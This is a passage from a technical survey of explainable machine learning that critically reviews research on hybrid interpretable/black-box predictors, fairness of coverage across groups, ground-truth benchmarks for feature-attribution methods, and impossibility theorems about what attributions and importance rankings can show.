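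They compared the algorithms on 15 datasets, using a score that averages accuracy over all levels of coverage. PI-CART and PI-Branches both averaged 85.4 across datasets, and CART-and-convert averaged 84.8 or 84.9, depending on its splitting rule. The methods differed by up to 10.9 points on several small datasets, but none was consistently ahead. The averages across datasets exclude three artificial problems on which PI-Branches did clearly better. In these problems, no single feature is informative on its own, so an algorithm that picks one split at a time has no basis for choosing one. PI-Branches also ran out of memory on the two largest datasets.

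Schwartz and colleagues explain the similar scores with a theorem. Let R be the error rate of the CART tree without deferral and R* the lowest error rate that any such tree could have. At any level of deferral, the gap in error between the converted tree and an ideal one is at most

R(1 − 2R*) + δ + α

where δ measures mistakes in the conversion and α measures how unevenly the black box's errors are spread over the inputs. (Strictly, the theorem concerns the trade-offs that a penalty on deferral can reach, and averages between them.) If δ and α are zero and the CART tree is the best possible, the gap is at most 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points.

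That is a weak limit, since 12.5 points is more than the difference between a simple tree and XGBoost on any dataset in Heile and colleagues' main comparison. The bound is smaller when the tree is accurate, but then it adds little to what is obvious. With R = R* = 0.10, it allows a gap of 0.08, but the gap could never have exceeded 0.10 anyway, because the converted tree need not defer and the ideal tree can't have an error below zero. The experiments provide better evidence than the theorem does that clever construction often helps little.

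The theorem implies that how the tree is built should matter when the black box is more accurate for some inputs than for others. Suppose the bank's model is excellent for salaried applicants and poor for the self-employed. An ordinary tree may put both groups in the same leaf, which then has to defer all of them to the model or none. A tree built to account for the model's errors can separate them. On an artificial dataset with a deliberately uneven black box, PI-CART and PI-Branches outperformed CART-and-convert.

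These results don't settle whether multistage trees are worth their extra complexity. Heile and colleagues also retrain the black box and use several trees, and they didn't use CART-and-convert as a baseline.

Schwartz and colleagues also applied the simple method to photographs of 200 bird species. One network predicts 112 concepts that people can understand, and a tree either uses these concepts to name the species or defers to a second network that works from the pixels. The combined predictor matched the accuracy of an established concept-based model while the tree classified 57% of the photographs. For those photographs, a reader can see how the tree got from the concepts to the species, but not how the first network detected the concepts.

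### Who gets a readable decision

Rules with an overall coverage of 50% can cover very different shares of different groups. Suppose 400 of the bank's 1,000 applicants are under 30, and the two rules cover 150 of them and 350 of the 600 older applicants. Coverage is then 37.5% for the younger group and 58.3% for the older one. This gap of 21 percentage points is unintended and arises because few people under 30 have both worked for five years and have little debt.

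Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, call the difference between the best-covered and worst-covered groups the interpretability coverage disparity. They also measure how arbitrary coverage is for each individual. Many hybrid predictors may be about equally accurate, and one may cover a person whom another defers. If a share q of these predictors cover her, the arbitrariness of her treatment is

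1 − 2|q − 1/2|

This is 0 if they all treat her the same way and 1 if half of them cover her. At q = 0.3 it is 0.6.

The search for many predictors of similar accuracy used four methods: hybrid rule sets, companion rule lists and both versions of HybridCORELS. Each was trained on resampled versions of COMPAS and two census datasets. With ten settings and 1,001 training runs per setting, each method produced 10,010 predictors. Duplicates were then removed, and only the most accurate predictors were kept.

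The share of people classified by the rules rather than the black box differed widely between groups for nearly every combination of method, dataset and sensitive attribute (age, gender or race). In several cases the gap approached 100 percentage points, so the rules classified almost everyone in one group and almost no one in another. For COMPAS, hybrid rule sets generally covered a smaller share of African Americans than of other racial groups. The treatment of individuals was also often arbitrary.

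Both problems were worst when overall coverage was between 25% and 75%, partly because the gap in coverage between groups can be larger in that range. If two groups are the same size, the gap can't exceed 20 points when overall coverage is 10%, but it can reach 100 points when overall coverage is 50%. The pattern therefore doesn't show that mixed predictors are inherently less fair. It still matters in practice, because hybrid predictors are most useful at middling coverage.

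Jabbar Zare and colleagues then modified HybridCORELS to discard any rule list whose coverage gap between groups exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 5 percentage points on the training data, the gaps on test data also fell substantially. Accuracy dropped slightly in some settings and rose in others, and the lists sometimes needed a few more rules. The small effect on accuracy is plausible because so many predictors have nearly the same accuracy that some of them are likely to have similar coverage across groups.

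The limit didn't make individual treatment less arbitrary. It controls how many people in each group get a readable decision, but not which people.

Equal coverage also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The bank could close its age gap by adding a crude rule that refuses young applicants, who would then have clear reasons for worse decisions. In the experiments, limiting the coverage gap had good side effects more often than bad ones. On COMPAS, HybridCORELS-Post correctly identified people who went on to reoffend at different rates for men and women. For the predictors with the highest coverage, tightening the limit on the gender gap in coverage from 25 to 5 points reduced this difference from about 0.25 to 0.18. The improvement varied across datasets, so a bank would have to check both coverage and outcomes.

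### Dividing explanations instead of predictions

In *Bootstrapping Trust in ML4Nets Solutions with Hybrid Explainability*, Elfandi, Sagalyn and colleagues describe a technique for managing computer networks in which the black box makes every prediction, and only the explanations are divided between a decision tree and local methods. The tree serves as a global surrogate for most decisions. For the "corner cases" that the tree doesn't explain, they apply several local methods, combine the results by majority vote, and add the resulting rules to the tree as new branches. This takes less computation than applying local methods to every case.

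In a preliminary test, the black box was a neural network that detects congestion from a signal's travel time between two points. Elfandi and colleagues labelled 1,000 measurements by hand and compared each model's output with these labels.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 88.1% | 119 |
| Original tree | 83.3% | 167 |
| Tree after majority voting | 90.0% | 100 |
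| Tree with added branches | 99.5% | 5 |

They count the tree's errors as corner cases and report that only 4 remained at the end, although an accuracy of 99.5% implies 5. The larger problem is that the test measures agreement with the correct labels, not with the network. The network makes 119 errors and the final tree makes 5, so the two must disagree on at least 114 measurements, which puts the tree's fidelity at 88.6% at most. The tree detects congestion much better than the network it is supposed to explain. On these figures, an operator would do better to use the tree for the predictions too, if it performs as well on new measurements.

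## Tests with known answers and theorems on what attributions can show

Nobody knows the true contribution of each feature in a black-box model, so most checks on an explanation are indirect. The results of deletion tests depend on what replaces the deleted features, and a surrogate can match a model's outputs while getting individual features' contributions wrong. Researchers can avoid both problems by building a model whose contributions they know and giving an explainer only query access to it.

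### Additive models as test cases

*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) used models that are sums of separate effects, each involving one feature or a small group of features. The value of an effect for a given input is its true contribution. The paper tested five explainers: KernelSHAP, SHAP with conditional removal, LIME, partial dependence, and MAPLE, which fits a linear model to existing data points that a random forest treats as similar to the input.

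These explainers return one number per feature, but an effect may involve several features. The software therefore links each true effect to every reported contribution that shares a feature with it, and compares the totals within each linked group. For the scoring formula 2a + b + 4ac with all features equal to 1, the effects 2a and 4ac form a group with the contributions of a and c. KernelSHAP's contributions of 4 and 2 sum to the correct total of 6, but so would 6 and 0, so the test doesn't measure whether an explainer divides an interaction sensibly. Carmichael and Scheirer separately score how closely the effects and contributions match up. A perfect match scores 1, and this formula scores 0.83.

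They first generated 2,000 random formulas with independent features. Errors grew with the number of features, interactions and features per interaction. KernelSHAP did best, explaining 91% of the formulas, while LIME explained only 39%. LIME failed on the more complicated formulas, which is the only reason it seemed to improve as formulas gained features.

The next table covers models trained on real data. Each neural network is a sum of smaller networks, so its true contributions are also known. The error is the cosine distance between the true and reported contributions, which is 0 if they point in the same direction, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are opposite.

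| Data and model | KernelSHAP | Conditional SHAP | LIME | MAPLE | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, smooth curves | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| Boston house prices, network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS, smooth curves | 0.000 | not tested | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| COMPAS, network | 0.001 | not tested | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
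| Home credit, smooth curves | 0.003 | not tested | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
| Home credit, network | 0.001 | not tested | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
| Handwritten digits, network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

KernelSHAP's near-perfect scores follow largely from how the test defines the correct answer. In a sum of separate effects, a feature's exact Shapley value with marginal removal is its effect minus that effect's average, and the test adds the average back. Interactions can't cause an error either, because exact Shapley values within a linked group always add up to the right total. KernelSHAP's errors on complicated formulas therefore probably come from sampling too few masks or background rows.

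The same definition also puts the other methods at a disadvantage. Conditional SHAP shares credit among correlated features, which counts as a mistake in this test. It did worse than KernelSHAP, which surprised Carmichael and Scheirer. For LIME, they multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. If an effect is x² and x is 0.5, even a coefficient that matched the slope of 1 exactly would give 0.5, twice the true contribution of 0.25.

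The errors can still matter in practice. The Boston network used a feature derived from the share of Black residents in each town. KernelSHAP recovered that feature's effect with a typical error of 0.13 times the effect's interquartile range. The error was 1.68 times that range for conditional SHAP, 3.04 for LIME and 3.59 for MAPLE. MAPLE missed the effect altogether, so an auditor who relied on it could have concluded that the network ignored race.

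Carmichael and Scheirer point out that their test can expose a poor explainer but can't prove that an explainer is faithful for every model. They also cite earlier work showing that someone can build a model to mislead LIME and SHAP.

### Predictors of Boolean formulae

Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, chose a different definition of the truth. Their models predict whether a logical formula is true or false, and the correct importance of a variable is its degree of responsibility:

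responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before changing this one would flip the result. A variable that can never flip the result, whichever others change, has a responsibility of 0.

Suppose a bank approves anyone with a steady job or a savings account, and an applicant has both. Losing the job wouldn't matter unless she had already lost the savings account, so k is 1 and each feature has a responsibility of 1/2. If the bank required both, losing either would flip the decision, and each would have a responsibility of 1. As with the two ferry sentences, the Shapley values are the same under both rules.

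Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues generated random formulae with 3 to 10 variables, ten monotonic and ten non-monotonic for each size. The monotonic formulae used only "and" and "or". The non-monotonic ones could also use "not" and "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers trained a neural network on each formula until it made no mistakes, then explained its output for every possible assignment of 12 inputs, some of which the formula did not use.

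The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the reported importances and the true responsibilities, where 0 is a perfect match. B-ReX is the paper's own method, which masks blocks of variables and repeatedly subdivides the blocks that affect the output.

| Method | Needs internals | Monotonic, 3 variables | Monotonic, 10 variables | Non-monotonic, 3 variables | Non-monotonic, 10 variables |
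|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | no | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.105 |
| Plain gradient | yes | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| Sampled Shapley values | no | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | no | 0.127 | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.303 |

Both Shapley methods did worse with more variables and on non-monotonic formulae. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues explain that an input to an "exclusive or" can raise or lower the output depending on the other input, which makes Shapley estimates sensitive to the sample of masks.

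Even exact Shapley values can fail here. If both inputs to an "exclusive or" are true, the result is false, and changing either input would make it true, so each has a responsibility of 1. With "false" as the baseline, whichever input is switched to true first raises the output by 1, and the other then lowers it by 1. Each input's Shapley value is the average of its effects in the two orders, so both values are 0.

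Poor estimation also seems to explain part of KernelSHAP's result. In a separate test on a formula that uses only "and", the sampled Shapley values picked out exactly the relevant variables for 88% of inputs, while KernelSHAP did so for 7%. Both methods estimate the same quantity, so the difference comes from how they sample and how many queries they make. All the methods except B-ReX ran on a software library's default settings, although 12 variables have only 4,096 masks, few enough to query all of them.

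B-ReX has an advantage because it is designed to estimate responsibility, just as KernelSHAP has one when the truth is a sum of effects. The divergence also compares only the relative sizes of the importances, so a method scores no better for distinguishing the bank's two policies, where the true values are 1/2 and 1/2 in one case and 1 and 1 in the other. KernelSHAP came first in one study and near the bottom in the other mainly because the two studies define importance differently. Anyone choosing a method from such results has to decide which definition fits their question.

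### Why a contribution may not show how the output would change

A refused applicant often wants to know what would happen if something about her changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues investigated whether attributions can answer this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They considered small changes to one feature and asked whether raising it would raise the output, or whether the output depends on it at all. A hospital would ask about dependence if it suspected that a model was using a watermark on X-rays.

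Their theorem applies to attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness, another name for Shapley's efficiency axiom: the contributions sum to the model's output minus its average over the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the contribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP with marginal removal has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions. The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for SHAP with conditional removal but leave the proof to future work.

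The theorem also requires the baseline to include some values outside the small range the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear models aren't.

The problem appears even in a model with a single feature. Completeness means that the feature's contribution must equal the output minus the average output over the baseline. Suppose an applicant has worked for 10 years, and the baseline consists of one person who has worked for 2 years and one who has worked for 18. The table gives the scores from three possible models, which follow straight lines between the listed points.

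| Years in work | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (baseline) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 10 (applicant) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 18 (baseline) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The average over the baseline is 0.40 for each model, so the contribution of years in work is +0.10 in all three. Yet two more years would raise the applicant's score by 0.04 under model A, lower it by 0.04 under model B and leave it unchanged under model C. Conversely, if model C gave the person with 2 years a score of 0.10 instead of 0.30, the contribution would double to +0.20, although the model would behave as before around 10 years.

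The proof generalises this construction. For any two behaviours near the applicant's value, Bilodeau and colleagues build one model with each behaviour, and make the models differ further away so that the feature gets the same contribution in both. Linearity lets them do this one feature at a time in a model with many features.

A user who sees only the contributions must then respond to both models in the same way. If she answers "the score would rise" with probability p, she is right with probability p about the rising model and 1 − p about the falling one. These probabilities sum to 1, as they would if she tossed a coin. Her sensitivity and specificity, each measured on the worst case, therefore can't sum to more than 1.

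### How often this happens in practice

A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out that contributions are a good guide for most real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analyse a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x. Here a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the applicant has x = 1. If the feature averages zero over the baseline, its contribution is positive when a exceeds 1/(1 − m), where m is the average of xⁿ. The slope at x = 1 is positive when a exceeds 1/n. With n = 2 and m = 0.6, the contribution and the slope have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

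They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. To find the true answers, they moved each feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output at 20 points. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in nearly every test. LIME and gradient-based methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images, where each feature was a single pixel.

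The test for whether to raise a feature makes SHAP look worse than necessary because it treats a larger contribution as a stronger reason to raise the feature. In a linear model, the SHAP contribution is the slope times the feature's distance from its average, so a helpful feature has a negative contribution for anyone whose value is below average. A user who knew the average could correct for this and recover the slope exactly. The test doesn't make this correction, so it would do little better than guessing even on many linear models. The same problem probably explains why Integrated Gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since no one's value is below the minimum.

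The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it holds however the user interprets the contributions. The experiments are still useful evidence about common practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival. Model A shows why that inference can fail. If the baseline were people with 8 and 12 years in work, the contribution of years would be zero even though the score rises steadily between them.

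The experiments in which LIME did better used a simplified version that samples close to the input and leaves out the default software's binning of tabular data, so the results don't reflect the errors that binning causes.

### Asking the model directly

An analyst with query access can change the feature and see what the model outputs. In the example, one query at 12 years distinguishes all three models. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach when the question is precise enough, and they calculate how many queries it needs.

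Suppose the analyst wants to know whether the output depends on a feature anywhere within a range of width δ. She queries the model at n random points in the range and reports a dependence if any output differs. She never reports one that isn't there, and she detects a change of at least ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where L is the steepest slope the model can have. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five queries detect the change 92% of the time.

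The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For a watermark of ten pixels and the same values of L, δ and ε, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting a dependence more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 queries. They make no assumptions about how the pixels act together, so their method has to search the whole space of combinations. If the hospital only wants to know whether erasing the whole watermark changes the output, one extra query per X-ray is enough.

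Querying the model directly about one feature at a time can take far less computation than an attribution. In the experiments on tabular data, KernelSHAP combined 500 masks with 100 rows of background data, which took about 50,000 queries per explanation. Finding the true answers took 20 queries per feature, or 200 for a table with ten features.

The guarantee depends on L, which an outsider rarely knows. It also excludes models with sudden jumps, such as decision trees, because they have no finite L. Random queries can still find a jump, but the formula no longer gives the chance of missing one. The answers apply only to the change the analyst tried, which may produce an applicant who couldn't exist.

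### Correlated features and retrained models

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns one fixed model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May, ask what happens when a bank retrains its model and ranks the features by overall importance again. They want the ranking to have three properties:

- Faithful: if one feature has a larger contribution than another in a model, it ranks higher.
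- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of contributions that sum to a total.

Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated. One training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another run with a different random seed produces one that relies more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking has to put one feature ahead of the other, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the second model, where the debt ratio contributes more, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

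The proof depends on one premise, called the Rashomon property: for any two features in a correlated group, the training procedure can produce models that rank them in opposite orders. The conclusion follows almost immediately, because no single order can match two opposite ones. Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premise, but not that real training procedures satisfy it.

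The premise is well supported when two features are interchangeable, such as two equally noisy measurements of the same quantity. If swapping them leaves the statistics of the data unchanged, and the class of models has no built-in preference between them, then swapping their roles in any model gives an equally accurate model that ranks them in the opposite order. Caraker and colleagues report that the order of two such features on a breast cancer dataset flipped between training runs 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

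The premise is much weaker for features that are merely correlated. If repayment depends on years in work and not on age, a correlation of 0.8 between them won't make a well-trained model rely more on age, provided there is enough data. Caraker and colleagues claim that any correlation above zero is enough for the premise to hold when the training algorithm treats features alike. But their proof assumes that both rankings of the features are then equally likely, which also requires the features to be interchangeable in the data. It also assumes that exact ties never occur, and they acknowledge that their argument for this is informal. The impossibility therefore holds for near-duplicates, but retraining the model is necessary to check whether it holds for other correlated features.

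They report instability in 68% of 77 public datasets, which suggests that near-duplicates or similar cases are common. Their formula for the severity of the instability is less convincing. For boosted trees, it predicts that the favoured feature's contribution will exceed the other's by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, or 5.3 at ρ = 0.9. Their simulations measured how often trees split on each feature, and the ratios were 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for depth 3 and 1.9 for depth 6. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

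Their remedy is to train many models and average the contributions. If income gets 0.30 and the debt ratio 0.10 in half of the models, and the reverse in the other half, both average 0.20 and the features tie. This makes the ranking more stable but no longer complete. Caraker and colleagues found that averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate to below 1%, but features that are nearly tied need more. The number needed is about 2.71σ²/Δ², where Δ is the average difference between the two contributions and σ is how much that difference varies between models. If Δ is a fifth of σ, it takes 68 models.

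An outsider who can only query the deployed model can't retrain it 25 times, and may not need to. One model refused the applicant, so she needs an explanation faithful to that model, even if the explanation would be different for next month's model. Stability matters more to a researcher studying which features predict repayment in general, or to a regulator checking whether the lender's stated reasons would still hold after retraining.

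### Finding regions where methods agree

Explanation methods can also disagree about a single model. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses the framework of Fumagalli and colleagues to trace the disagreement to two choices. The first is whether a method credits a feature with none, a share or all of its interactions. For the steady job in the scoring formula 2a + b + 4ac, these options give 2, 4 and 6. The second is whether the method uses a fixed baseline, marginal removal or conditional removal.

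Neither choice matters where features don't interact and aren't correlated. GRANITE therefore divides the inputs into regions where interactions and correlations are weak. Among applicants who all have a steady job, the formula becomes 2 + b + 4c, and every method gives a clean repayment record a contribution of 4, provided the baseline also comes from that group.

To find the regions, the analyst picks two explanations to compare, such as one that ignores interactions and one that includes them fully. The software then builds a small decision tree. At each step, it tries splits on every feature and keeps the one that most reduces the explanations' total disagreement within the resulting regions. It stops at a set depth or when a region would contain too few cases, and removes splits that reduce disagreement too little. The readable tree adds another white-box part to the explanation of the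 black box.

Herbinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with the model

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

X₂ and X₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, X₁ averages zero, and X₄ varies around the value of X₃. For a case where all four features equal 1, the contributions are:

| Contribution | All inputs | After splitting |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, ignoring interactions | 0 | 3 (where X₂ = 1) |
| X₁, with interactions in full | 3 | 3 (where X₂ = 1) |
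| X₄, marginal removal, ignoring interactions | 2 | 0 (where X₃ = 1) |
| X₄, conditional removal, ignoring interactions | 2.76 | 0 (where X₃ = 1) |

Splitting on X₂ usefully settles the disagreement about X₁, because the effect of X₁ reverses when X₂ changes sign. The methods now agree about X₄ too, but because the split changed the comparison group. Both give 0, a value neither gave before, because X₄ = 1 is exactly average among cases with X₃ = 1. A reader therefore needs to know the region to interpret the number.

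On records of hourly bicycle rentals, the regions removed most of the disagreement. The table gives the share that remained on test data for boosted trees. Three levels of splits allow at most eight regions.

| Methods compared | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions ignored or in full, single predictions | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Interactions ignored or in full, overall importance | 42% | 16% | 6% |
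| Marginal or conditional removal, single predictions | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Marginal or conditional removal, overall importance | 26% | 6% | 3% |

Some of the regions make sense. Rentals peak during rush hours on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so splitting on working days explains much of the disagreement about the hour's effect. Herbinger and colleagues concede that smoothly varying effects may need many regions, which would make the explanation hard to read. With marginal removal, the method also needs about ten million queries for 1,000 cases with ten features, because it combines each feature's value from every case with the remaining features of every other case.

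The percentages probably overstate the gain in understanding. Inputs within a small region are similar, so the contributions tend to shrink along with the differences between methods. If a region contains only one applicant, there is nobody to compare her with, so every contribution is zero and all the methods agree.

Agreement between attribution methods also can't replace querying the model directly. The three models of years in work have only one feature, so the methods have no interactions or correlations to handle differently. Marginal and conditional removal both give +0.10 for all three models, whether or not interactions are counted, but this doesn't tell the applicant whether two more years would help her.
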